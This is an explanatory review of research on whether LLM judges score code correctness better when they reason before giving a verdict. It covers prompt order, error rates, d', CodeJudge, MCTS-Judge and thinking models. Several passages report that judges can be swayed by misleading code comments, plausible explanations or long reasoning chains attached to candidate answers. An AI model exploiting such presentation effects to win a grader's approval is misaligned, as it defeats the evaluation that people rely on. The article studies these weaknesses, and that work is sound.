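# Does asking a judge model to reason before grading improve or worsen its scoring of code correctness?

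## What does it mean for a judge to reason before grading, and how is its scoring measured?

A judge model is a large language model used to assess work rather than produce it. When the work is a program, the judge usually assesses whether the code is correct, meaning that it meets its written requirement. The judge reads the requirement and the code and returns a verdict, normally without running anything. This is one form of "LLM-as-a-judge", the wider practice of using models to grade anything from chat replies to medical advice.

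Programs are easier to study than chat replies because researchers can often check them independently of the judge. They run a program on test inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. They label the program "correct" if it passes and "buggy" if it fails, though the label can be wrong, for instance when the tests miss a bug. They then measure the judge's quality by how well its verdicts agree with these labels.

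Researchers disagree on whether that agreement gets better or worse when the judge reasons in writing. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that judges rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. One might expect reasoning to help, since a human reviewer who works through the code should do better than one who glances at it. Researchers disagree partly because they use "reasoning" to mean different things and measure improvement in different ways.

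### Why models judge code at all

A model judge can be useful when code is hard to test. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CODEJUDGE*, point out that many programming tasks come with no tests, or with tests that miss unusual inputs. For some tasks, such as web scraping, a tester must first build stand-ins for the outside systems that the program connects to. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, note that running code also requires someone to manage an execution environment, which becomes a bottleneck when there are many candidate programs to check.

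An older way to grade code without tests is to compare its text with a known correct solution. This works poorly, because two programs can look alike and behave differently, or the reverse. Tong and Zhang give the example of a function that should alphabetize the letters in each word of a sentence. CodeBLEU, a standard measure of overlap, gave 0.852 to a version that didn't join the sorted letters back into words and 0.851 to a correct version written differently from the known solution.

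Automated systems also act on judge models' verdicts. In software agents, which plan and revise code over many steps, a judge may rank candidate patches before anyone compiles or reviews them, or decide when the agent should stop. If the judge is wrong, the system discards a good patch or keeps a bad one.

Judging can be pointwise or pairwise. In pointwise judging, the model sees one program and answers yes or no, or gives a score, e.g. from one to five. In pairwise judging, it sees two programs and picks the better one. The benchmark of Jiang and colleagues has 5,352 pairs, each with one response that passed verification and one that failed. Every judge sees each pair twice, with the order swapped, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because a judge in this setup must choose one of the two, it cannot be too harsh or too lenient overall. Only a pointwise judge can reject everything, so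 the dispute about explanations and rejected code is mostly about pointwise judging.

### One program under four arrangements

The following function should return the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. It comes from QuixBugs, a collection of small algorithms with known defects.

```
def gcd(a, b):
    if b == 0:
        return a
    else:
        return gcd(a % b, b)
```

The remainder `a % b` is in the wrong place. The call gcd(35, 21) leads to gcd(14, 21), which then calls itself with the same arguments forever. The last line should read `return gcd(b, a % b)`. A judge that spots the fault could report it under any of four arrangements.

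| Arrangement | What the prompt asks for | What the model writes, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | YES or NO, nothing else | NO |
| Verdict-first | YES or NO, then an explanation and a fix | NO; the trace of gcd(35, 21); the corrected line |
| Rationale-first | Analysis, then YES or NO | The trace of gcd(35, 21); NO |
| Thinking model with a verdict-only prompt | YES or NO, nothing else | A long chain of reasoning, often hidden, which may include the trace; NO |

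The second row describes a real review by Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Farrag (2026) reports it in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* The repaired function returned 7 for the example and passed the QuixBugs tests. The other rows illustrate what a judge with the same insight would write.

Studies name these arrangements differently. Jin and Chen compare a verdict-only prompt ("Direct") with two verdict-first prompts. "Direct+Explain" adds an explanation, while "Full" has the model answer YES or NO and, if the answer is NO, explain why and then fix the code. None of the three asks for analysis before the verdict. In Tong and Zhang's method, the model first lists what the task requires, examines the code's logic and reports anything missing, then turns that report into a decision. The usual rationale-first prompt, called chain-of-thought prompting, is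 simpler and tells the model to think step by step before answering.

A thinking model reasons without such an instruction. Jiang and colleagues define it as a model that uses a long chain of thought in which it can backtrack and check itself. This ability comes from training, whereas the prompt sets the order of verdict and explanation, so one judge can fit more than one row of the table. A thinking model with a verdict-first prompt reasons in hidden text, gives its verdict, and then explains it. Farrag ran Claude Haiku at a high effort setting for the gcd review, so hidden reasoning may have come before the visible NO.

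### What the order of writing allows

Most language models write from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes probabilities for the next token from everything that is already there, meaning the prompt and whatever it has written so far. Under a rationale-first prompt, the model draws its verdict from

p(verdict | prompt, analysis)

and the analysis can change the outcome, for better or worse. Under a verdict-first prompt it draws the two parts in the opposite order:

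p(verdict | prompt), then p(explanation | prompt, verdict)

The first of these expressions does not include the explanation. An explanation written after the verdict may be accurate and useful to a developer, but it cannot have informed that verdict. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point about prompts in general, that a model that must state its conclusion first commits to an answer before generating the relevant reasoning.

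However, the prompt does appear in the first expression, and it includes the request for an explanation. A judge told to justify and repair what it rejects starts from a different text than a judge told to answer in one word. Farrag measured the difference by giving six models the same programs under both prompts. Among 2,537 pairs of verdicts on programs labelled correct, 158 went from YES under the verdict-only prompt to NO under the explain-and-fix prompt, and 22 went the other way. Verdicts also changed in 2.6% of 3,341 repeated requests with an identical prompt, but random variation of that kind would not favour one direction so heavily.

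The order of reasoning and grading can matter outside code as well. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a version of GPT-4 rated dialogues. In one output format, its mean score was 5.34 when it gave reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, although the reasons were similar. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared the two orders on medical and scientific answers. Judges that gave the verdict first accepted more of the answers that met a criterion and more of those that did not. The authors suggest that giving the verdict first may be safer for a weak judge, because a mistaken critique cannot then distort the verdict.

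A prompt cannot guarantee the order of reasoning and verdict, though. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, checked whether pairwise judges opened with their choice. Three Qwen3 judges failed to do so on 12% to 49% of pairs, while two other models failed on under 3%. On up to 5.5% of pairs, a judge opened with one choice, then reasoned and settled on the other. A researcher who reads only the first token would record the wrong verdict in those cases.

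A diffusion language model fills in a whole passage over a series of steps rather than writing from left to right, so in principle a justification at the end could shape a verdict at the beginning. This made little difference in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026), which covers fact-checking. The verdict of the diffusion model LLaDA-8B settled within the first few steps, well before the justification was complete, whichever order the prompt requested.

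### The judge's reasoning and the candidate's

All four arrangements concern text that the judge writes. Some studies instead use "chain of thought" to mean reasoning that accompanies the candidate answer and that the judge reads as part of what it grades.

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) has a "CoT" condition in which the prompt includes a note saying that answer A provides step-by-step reasoning and answer B only a conclusion. With this note, the accuracy of the judge Qwen3-4B on code repair rose from 74.4% to 82.9% when A was correct and fell from 79.8% to 71.4% when B was correct. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed judges the reasoning that had produced an answer. On a set of factual questions where 23.2% of the answers were right, the judge Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers without the reasoning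 and 88.0% with it.

These findings concern how easily a candidate's presentation sways a judge, and they don't show whether a judge should reason before grading. In every condition of their experiment, including the baseline, Zhao and colleagues prompted the judge to work out its own answer and explain itself before giving a verdict.

### Two error rates, and why accuracy can mislead

A pointwise judge can make two kinds of error. A false rejection is a NO on a correct program, such as the repaired gcd function, and a false acceptance is a YES on a buggy program, such as the original one. Jin and Chen call false rejections "false negatives" and false acceptances "false positives", because in their study a positive is a correct program. In a study of bug detection, these terms would normally have the opposite meanings. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the judge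 rejects, and the false-acceptance rate is the share of buggy programs that it accepts.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the test labels, blends the two. If b is the share of programs that are buggy, then

accuracy = (1 − b) × (1 − false-rejection rate) + b × (1 − false-acceptance rate)

so the same judge has a different accuracy on every mix of programs. Consider an invented judge that rejects 80% of buggy programs and 10% of correct ones. Its owner then changes the prompt, and the judge now rejects 90% of buggy programs and 20% of correct ones.

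| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 80% | 90% |
| Correct programs rejected | 10% | 20% |
| Accuracy if 10% of programs are buggy | 89% | 81% |
| Accuracy if 50% are buggy | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy if 90% are buggy | 81% | 89% |

Whether the new prompt looks harmful, neutral or helpful depends on the mix of correct and buggy programs. It looks neutral when the mix is even, which is common in research. Jin and Chen, for example, pair each task's correct program with a buggy one, and in such a design accuracy is the same under both prompts.

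How far a developer should trust a rejection also depends on the mix of correct and buggy submissions. Using corrected labels and holding the judge's error rates fixed, Farrag projected how often the judge's rejections would be wrong with the explain-and-fix prompt. If 10% of submissions were buggy, 34.7% of rejections would fall on correct code, compared with 12.1% if 30% were buggy.

One remedy is to give correct and buggy programs equal weight. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging the share of positives and the share of negatives that a judge gets right. This average carries the same information as Youden's J, which for code judges is the share of buggy programs rejected minus the share of correct programs rejected. Neither measure depends on the proportion of buggy programs. In one of the paper's cases, where 8.3% of responses violated a safety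 policy, judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the other responses, while judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B had the higher plain accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but A had the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses the same kind of difference as its main measure, because a reviewer that flags everything would catch every fault but be useless.

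### Strictness and discrimination

The hypothetical judge now rejects more programs, both correct and incorrect, so it has become stricter. Signal detection theory offers a way to test separately whether it has also become better at telling the two apart.

Suppose the judge assigns each program an internal suspicion score and answers NO when the score passes a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of correct programs follow a bell curve, and those of buggy programs follow another of the same width but with a higher average. Discrimination is then the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, and strictness depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the judge reject more correct programs and more buggy ones, but doesn't change the curves.

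Both quantities follow from the two rejection rates. Let z be the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(80%) = 0.84 and z(90%) = 1.28. Then

d' = z(share of buggy programs rejected) − z(share of correct programs rejected)

measures discrimination. For the old prompt, d' = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. For the new prompt, d' = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. The judge is no better than before. Strictness is the average of the same two z values, which Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, call the criterion c. It rises from −0.22 to +0.22.

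Youden's J also stays at 0.70 here, but only because the numbers are symmetrical. If the judge became stricter still and rejected half of all correct programs, the same d' of 2.12 would imply that it rejects about 98% of buggy ones, and J would fall to 0.48. J, like balanced accuracy, measures how good the verdicts are at the current threshold. d' is the better guide to whether reasoning has improved the judge's ability to tell correct code from buggy code, because it reflects how good the verdicts could be if someone moved the threshold.

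In practice, a judge's strictness can shift with little change in its discrimination. Cai and colleagues gave 14 judges candidate answers to questions about images, with or without a plausible supporting explanation from the candidate. With a plain justification, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell by 12.7 percentage points, and the share of right answers they rejected fell by 10.7 points. The criterion moved clearly towards acceptance, while the average change in d' was indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy fell by less than two points, which hid a considerable loss in the detection of wrong answers.

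In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models judged answers to 600 difficult exam questions. Detailed prompts rarely changed the judges' accuracy, but they reduced the share of errors that were false acceptances by 28.9 percentage points. Lowering the models' reasoning effort affected neither measure. This last result may not apply to code, because these judges were given the correct answers and so had less to work out.

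Strictness and discrimination can also change together. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied the temperature of three models, which controls how random their output is, and found that both changed. Readers can't tell from a study that reports only one error rate, or only accuracy, whether strictness, discrimination or both changed.

d' also assumes equal-width bell curves, and testing that assumption requires graded scores or probabilities from the judge, not just two yes-or-no rates. The measure is unstable when either rate is near 0% or 100%. A judge that rejects 99.9% of buggy programs instead of 99% gains 0.76 in d', although it rejects only nine more buggy programs per thousand. A judge that rejects every buggy program has no finite d'.

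## Do prompts that ask for analysis first score code better than prompts for a bare verdict?

Prompts that ask for analysis first score code better in most published comparisons, but the gains range from almost nothing to tens of percentage points, and in some cases prompts for a bare verdict do better. Nearly all of the direct comparisons date from 2023 to early 2025 and used GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama 3 and other models far weaker than today's, so they are better evidence about those models than about current ones.

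Zhuo (2023) ran an early test with GPT-3.5-Turbo in *ICE-Score*. The ICE-Score prompt gives the judge criteria and evaluation steps, then asks for a score from 0 to 4. For a rationale-first version, Zhuo added the words "Step-by-step Evaluation:" at the end and used fixed rules to extract the score from the output. Agreement with human ratings across all programs rose slightly, from a Kendall's τ of 0.546 to 0.579, where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Using GPT-4 without the extra words raised τ slightly more, to 0.592.

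However, those ratings came from developers who judged how useful each snippet was, not from tests. Usefulness is only a rough measure of correctness, and even the benchmark's reference solutions averaged only 3.4 out of 4. Zhuo did not run the step-by-step version on the programs that had test labels.

### CodeJudge: one call to analyse, another to decide

Tong and Zhang did use test labels. Their method, CodeJudge, splits the job in two:

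1. The first call gives the judge the task description and the program, and optionally a correct reference solution. The prompt tells the judge to identify what the task requires, work through the program's logic, check that the program covers every requirement, and conclude. It also forbids the judge to write a corrected version.
2. The second call contains only the text of that analysis. The model outputs "Yes" if the analysis found the program correct and "No" otherwise.

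The prompt for the second call, which Tong and Zhang describe as a double-check, includes neither the task nor the program. The call can turn a rambling analysis into a clear verdict but can't check the analysis against the code.

The CodeJudge paper tests its method against a prompt that asks only for a verdict, using HumanEval-X, a set of introductory programming problems in Python, Java, C++, JavaScript and Go. A second experiment compares CodeJudge with plain chain-of-thought prompting and with a combination of the two. Both experiments use GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge.

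| Prompt | Accuracy with reference solution | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | |
| Bare verdict | 75.96% | 65.15% |
| CodeJudge | 80.56% | 73.13% |
| *Second experiment* | | |
| CodeJudge | 81.63% | 74.43% |
| Chain of thought | 77.65% | 68.56% |
| CodeJudge plus chain of thought | 78.60% | 72.16% |

CodeJudge scored 4.6 points higher than the bare verdict with a reference solution and 8.0 points higher without one. Plain chain of thought scored 1.7 and 3.4 points higher, respectively, but those figures compare scores from two different experiments, and CodeJudge's own score differs by more than a point between them. It is therefore unclear whether plain chain of thought helped when the judge had a reference solution. Adding chain of thought to CodeJudge lowered accuracy by two to three points.

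The gains were larger on harder problems. On 100 competition-level tasks from APPS, a Python benchmark, CodeJudge raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 52.67% to 68.33% with a reference solution and from 40.33% to 57.00% without one. On BigCodeBench, where programs must call many different libraries, accuracy without a reference solution rose from 41.67% to 54.56%.

Weaker judges also tended to gain more. Averaged over the five languages of HumanEval-X, without reference solutions, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 69.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 77.4% to 81.7% for Llama-3-70B. Some of this gain may come from a change in how strictly the judges grade. On the Go programs, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.2%, but the correlation between its verdicts and the test labels fell from 0.331 to 0.295. This would happen if its new strictness better suited the mix of correct and incorrect programs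 but it was no better at telling them apart. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the correlation on HumanEval-X rose from 0.390 to 0.502 along with accuracy, so its improvement looks real.

CodeJudge still gave many wrong verdicts. Tong and Zhang read 600 of them, many from APPS. In 53% the judge had misread the program's logic, in 26% it had misunderstood what the task required, and in 21% it had demanded error handling that the task did not call for.

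### Two ways that step-by-step reasoning failed

Tong and Zhang also looked at why chain of thought did worse than their method. In one of their examples, a function should take a list of positive integers and return the greatest integer that appears at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none.

The submitted program is correct. It counts how often each integer appears, then checks the integers from largest to smallest and returns the first one whose count is high enough. But the judge began its evaluation by saying that the program "does not cover all the required functionalities". It then claimed as support that the program ignores how often each integer appears, although the program compares each integer with its count before returning it.

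The prompt asked for reasoning first, but the judge gave its verdict in the first sentence, so the rest of its response was in effect an explanation of that verdict.

In the other example, the function should find the rightmost vowel that stands between two consonants in a word. The submitted program has an empty body. The judge noticed this, wrote a complete version, and then concluded that "this code snippet" met the requirements. The step that condensed the evaluation into a verdict therefore relied on praise for the judge's program, not the submitted one. CodeJudge bans corrected versions, which directly addresses this failure, but nothing in its prompt stops a judge from opening with a conclusion.

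The first failure produced a false rejection and the second pointed towards a false acceptance. Tong and Zhang don't report how often either occurred, so the examples can't show whether chain of thought made GPT-3.5-Turbo stricter or more lenient overall.

### MCTS-Judge: a search over many small analyses

A judge might do better with several independent analyses, since a single one can go wrong in its first sentence. *MCTS-Judge* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea using Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs. The search tries many sequences of choices and returns more often to those that have led to good results. In this method, each choice is the next question to ask about the code being judged.

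1. Before the search, GPT-4o writes test cases from the task description. It checks each one five times, and the method drops any that fail a check.
2. The judge model then builds a path of up to nine steps. A typical step asks about one aspect of the program, such as its logic, and the judge writes an analysis and condenses it into a yes or no. It can also skip a step.
3. The path's verdict combines a majority vote over these answers with one overall evaluation.
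4. The judge simulates the program on three of the test cases, following the code line by line without running it. It does this seven times per case and takes the majority result. The simulation counts the program as correct only if it passes all three.
5. If the path's verdict agrees with the simulation, the path earns a reward. After eight paths, the method samples one of them, favouring those with high rewards, and returns its verdict.

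The choice of the next step s depends mainly on a standard formula:

UCT(s) = Q(s)/N(s) + α × √(ln N_parent(s) / N(s))

Q(s) is the total reward earned by paths through the step, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent(s) is the number of visits to the previous step. The first term favours steps that have led to rewards, and the second favours steps the search has rarely tried. The constant α, set to 3, balances the two.

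One example in the paper shows how several analyses can help. The task is to check whether two words use the same set of characters, regardless of how often each occurs. The program sorts both words and compares the results, so it wrongly treats "ab" and "aab" as different. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B on its own accepted the program, calling it an efficient check for anagrams. Under MCTS-Judge, three of the eight steps accepted the program and five rejected it, mostly because sorting takes frequency into account. The majority verdict was therefore correct.

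Wang and colleagues tested five judge models with reference solutions. Each cell below gives accuracy for the bare verdict, CodeJudge and MCTS-Judge, in that order.

| Judge model | APPS | BigCodeBench | HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 62 / 68 / 79% | 63.3 / 63.3 / 71.2% | 66.7 / 81.1 / 85.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B | 41 / 62 / 80% | 51.8 / 52.5 / 62.5% | 65.8 / 69.4 / 79.9% |
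| Codestral-22B | 62 / 54 / 72% | 42.8 / 49.0 / 68.8% | 70.2 / 72.4 / 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 / 53 / 62% | 43.2 / 63.9 / 71.8% | 65.3 / 72.1 / 74.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65 / 72 / 76% | 72.4 / 70.7 / 79.1% | 85.2 / 85.8 / 87.4% |

MCTS-Judge beat the bare verdict in all 15 cases, by 14.3 points on average. GPT-4o-mini, the best judge when giving a bare verdict, gained least on HumanEval-X, at 2.3 points. The APPS sample has 100 tasks, so gaps of a few points there mean little.

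The middle figures come from an independent test of CodeJudge and are less favorable to it than the original results. CodeJudge beat the bare verdict in 11 of the 15 cases, tied in one and lost in three, with an average gain of 5.1 points.

The baseline may not always have been a bare verdict. The judges were told to answer only Yes or No, but in the anagram case DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B wrote two sentences of praise first. If this happened often, many of the baseline verdicts also followed a short rationale.

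An ablation, which adds the parts of a method one at a time, shows where the largest gain came from. Wang and colleagues ran it on APPS with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 41% |
| All the small analyses, majority vote, no search | 54% |
| Search rewarded by the judge's self-consistency or self-evaluation | 65% |
| Search rewarded by simulated tests | 78% |
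| Full method, where the judge also helps choose steps | 80% |

Written analysis from several angles accounts for 13 points of the 39-point rise from 41% to 80%. Another 13 came from replacing the judge's own opinion of its reasoning with simulated tests written by GPT-4o, a stronger model. The full rise is therefore a poor estimate of what a developer would gain by adding "analyse first" to a prompt.

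### Writing test cases before scoring

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini-2.0-Flash judged code less accurately when it wrote a few tests and then reasoned through them. This method is a simpler version of the simulated testing that succeeded in MCTS-Judge.

The study used 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, each with one correct and one incorrect Python solution that people had submitted, and no programs were run. The ordinary prompt already asked for a rationale before the verdict. The alternative used two model calls. The first generated at least three test cases, each with an input and an expected output but no explanation. The second gave the judge those tests and told it to reason through the program's behaviour on them before giving its verdict.

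| | Ordinary rationale-first prompt | Tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 79.7% | 63.8% |
| Buggy programs rejected | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Average of the two | 71.6% | 66.75% |

The judge became stricter, and false rejections rose from 20.3% to 36.2%. It also became worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, with the signal-detection measure d' falling from about 1.18 to 0.87. A likely cause is that the first call produced wrong expected outputs, since it had to state what a correct program would return without working it out in writing. A correct program will seem to fail a test whose expected output is wrong. Moon and colleagues did not check this explanation.

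The result fits a baseline in the MCTS-Judge experiments. When GPT-4o judged programs by test cases alone, it was right 60.3% of the time on HumanEval-X, a lower accuracy than any of the five judges achieved with a bare verdict. MCTS-Judge itself screened its tests, repeated each simulation seven times and used the outcome only to choose between analyses. Letting unscreened tests decide the verdict directly is much riskier than this approach.

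Writing tests first did help in one way, by making the judge less sensitive to misleading comments. To see whether superficial features sway a judge, Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed what a program does. The comments lowered the acceptance of correct programs by 10.8 points under the ordinary prompt, compared with 3.3 points when the judge wrote tests first. Even so, the tests-first judge accepted fewer correct programs than the ordinary one under every such manipulation.

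Their baseline results also show that a rationale-first prompt does little to determine how strict a judge is. Given the same prompt and Python programs, GPT-4o rejected 15.3% of correct solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.8%, and Llama-3.1-8B 88.0%.

### Calls, reference solutions and tokens

All of these experiments change the number of model calls as well as the order of reasoning and verdict. A bare verdict takes one call, CodeJudge takes two, and MCTS-Judge takes dozens. CodeJudge's second call may help simply because it extracts the verdict from a finished analysis, so an analysis that reverses its conclusion partway through can still yield a clear verdict. Testing this would require running the same analysis prompt with one call and with two.

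More calls also use more tokens. A bare verdict needs about one token, while MCTS-Judge used 2,065 reasoning tokens per program on APPS, plus the equivalent of 412 for simulation. A fair control would use a similar number of tokens without analysis, for example by taking a vote over many bare verdicts. Neither Tong and Zhang nor Wang and colleagues included such a control. The majority vote in the ablation comes closest, but each of its votes is based on a written analysis.

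Giving the judge a reference solution can matter as much as asking it to reason. On BigCodeBench, showing GPT-3.5-Turbo a correct solution raised its bare-verdict accuracy by 24 points, nearly twice what CodeJudge added without one. Developers often have no correct solution to show the judge, so the results without reference solutions are closer to real use. Without them, Tong and Zhang found larger gains from CodeJudge, but Wang and colleagues found that its average gain shrank from 5.1 to 2.3 points. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on BigCodeBench even fell, from 71.1% with a bare verdict to 57.5% with CodeJudge.

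Both studies also leave out the two error rates, which matter because judges of that generation could be very lenient. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on Java and Python functions, and the best, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong implementations. On a benchmark where most programs fail, such a judge would become more accurate just by rejecting more programs.

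### Evidence from 2026

The nearest recent evidence compares two kinds of reasoning. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 pairs of patches (proposed changes to a software project) and asked whether both would produce the same test results. The model could search the project's files but not run its code. In one condition, it reasoned freely before answering. In the other, it had to fill in a template before concluding, stating what each patch changes, what each test would do under each patch and why, and a counterexample if the results differ.

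On 170 difficult pairs, accuracy rose from 78.2% with free reasoning to 88.8% with the template. The model correctly labeled more of the equivalent pairs (93.0%, up from 78.0%) and more of the non-equivalent ones (82.9%, up from 78.6%), so a shift towards one answer can't explain the gain.

One pair of patches came from Django, a web framework. Both were meant to print a year as two digits, and one called a function named `format`. When the model reasoned freely, it assumed this was Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. With the template, it traced the call and found that the file defines its own `format`, which expects a date and would crash when given a number.

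The template also led the model to take 2.8 times as many steps, so the effects of structure and effort are hard to separate. In a second experiment, Ugare and Chandra had Opus 4.5 judge whether each of 200 patches was equivalent to a known correct fix. It scored 86.0% in a single call, 87.0% when it explored the project for about 20 steps and reasoned freely, and 93.0% with the template and about 38 steps. The gain of only one point without the template suggests that extra effort alone may not explain the improvement.

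Neither experiment included a bare-verdict condition, and the verdict-first prompts of Jin and Chen, which Farrag reused, can't substitute for one. *SLMJury* (2026) has a suitable design, in which judges either answer with one word, within 10 tokens, or reason step by step for up to 8,192 tokens before the verdict. But its judges compare answers to questions with a reference, rather than checking programs against a requirement. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published the equivalent comparison for code with current models.

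## Do models trained to think before answering judge code better?

Models trained to think before answering are usually better than other models at picking the correct one of two programs. Small thinking models have also done this better with thinking switched on than off. Far fewer studies have tested whether thinking helps a judge that accepts or rejects one program at a time, and their results are mixed.

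### CodeJudgeBench

The main comparison of thinking and non-thinking judges is CodeJudgeBench, which Jiang and colleagues released in 2025 and published in 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Its pairs draw on a collection of 1,055 competition problems and cover three tasks:

- In code generation (2,103 pairs), the judge sees two programs for the same problem and picks the correct one.
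- In code repair (2,409 pairs), it also sees a faulty program with its error message, and picks the repair that works.
- In unit test generation (840 pairs), it sees two tests, each with an input and an expected output, and picks the one whose expected output is right.

Strong models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote the responses, so the mistakes are often subtle. Seventeen of the 26 judges are thinking models. The table gives the accuracy of nine judges.

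| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Non-thinking* | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.2% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| *Thinking* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3% | 70.9% | 65.7% | 67.6% |
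| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |

Every thinking model averaged higher than every non-thinking model. The lowest thinking average was 62.6%, and the highest non-thinking average was 59.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Size mattered less than thinking, as Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically to judge, Self-Taught-70B and Skywork-Critic-70B (56.0%). Its lead came from code generation and repair, since on unit tests it did little better than guessing. But Jiang and colleagues found that all the thinking models were still sensitive to changes such as reordering the responses, renaming variables or adding misleading comments.

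The prompt for general-purpose models told even the non-thinking ones to write their own solution first and then compare the two responses with it. For these models, the benchmark therefore compares trained thinking with prompted reasoning. The closest to a bare verdict came from two AceCodeRM models, which output only a score and averaged 52.9% and 55.3%.

The benchmark also sorts its pairs by difficulty, according to how many of the best judges got them right. On easy code-generation pairs, Qwen3-32B scored 98% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73%. On hard pairs, they scored 47% and 44%. The best judges are thinking models, so a pair counts as easy largely because thinking models got it right. The wider gap on easy pairs therefore doesn't show that thinking helps mainly with easy code.

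### Other differences between the judges

Thinking and non-thinking judges also differ in age, training data and coding skill, and any of these could explain part of the gap. Average accuracy rose by 8.5 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cannot think before answering, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can. It rose by another 12.3 points with Claude 4 Sonnet, also a thinking model, so a newer generation can improve accuracy more than the step that introduced thinking.

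Four other judges are more closely comparable because they all start from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. One is that thinking model itself, which averaged 64.7%, and the other three are versions that different teams trained further for different purposes.

| Further training | Resulting judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% |
| Judging | RM-R1-14B | 63.1% |
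| Writing code | DeepCoder-14B | 66.0% |
| Maths, then code | AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 73.9% |

All four models think before answering, but their average scores differ by up to almost 11 points. Training on maths and code problems made the model a much better judge, but training it to judge made it slightly worse. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which scored 62.6%, compared with 67.7% for the model it started from.

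Jiang and colleagues suggest that the data for training judges contains too little code because it often focuses on general human preferences. The prompt may also have contributed, since RM-R1 ran with its developers' own prompt, which has the model write a grading rubric before comparing the responses.

### One model with thinking on and off

Some recent models let the user switch thinking on or off, so the two modes can be compared without differences in training. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared them in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a general benchmark of paired responses. They kept the prompt the same and showed every pair in both orders.

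In RewardBench's "Reasoning" category, which mixes maths and code, thinking raised accuracy from 51.5% to 70.3% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 65.8% to 86.9% for the 1.7-billion model, and 77.1% to 96.1% for the 4-billion model. The largest model was right only with thinking on 16.6% of items and only without it on 1.7%.

Unlike the CodeJudge and MCTS-Judge experiments, this study also compares reasoning with other uses of extra computation. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

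| Method | Accuracy | Computation relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off (baseline) | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Combining several answers | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 79.2% | 8.7 |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 1.6 |
| Thinking on | 96.1% | 2.5 |

Combining several answers used more computation than thinking and gained less than a point, so the benefit of thinking can't come just from spending more computation. A reference answer was the best alternative, but a stronger model has to write it.

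The 19-point gain may not hold for harder pairs. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, scored only 71% on code generation in CodeJudgeBench, so the two responses in each RewardBench pair are probably much easier to tell apart.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three benchmarks, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Thinking helped most in maths and coding, where the judge often has to check intermediate steps. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy there, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Larger models had less room to improve because they judged more accurately without thinking.

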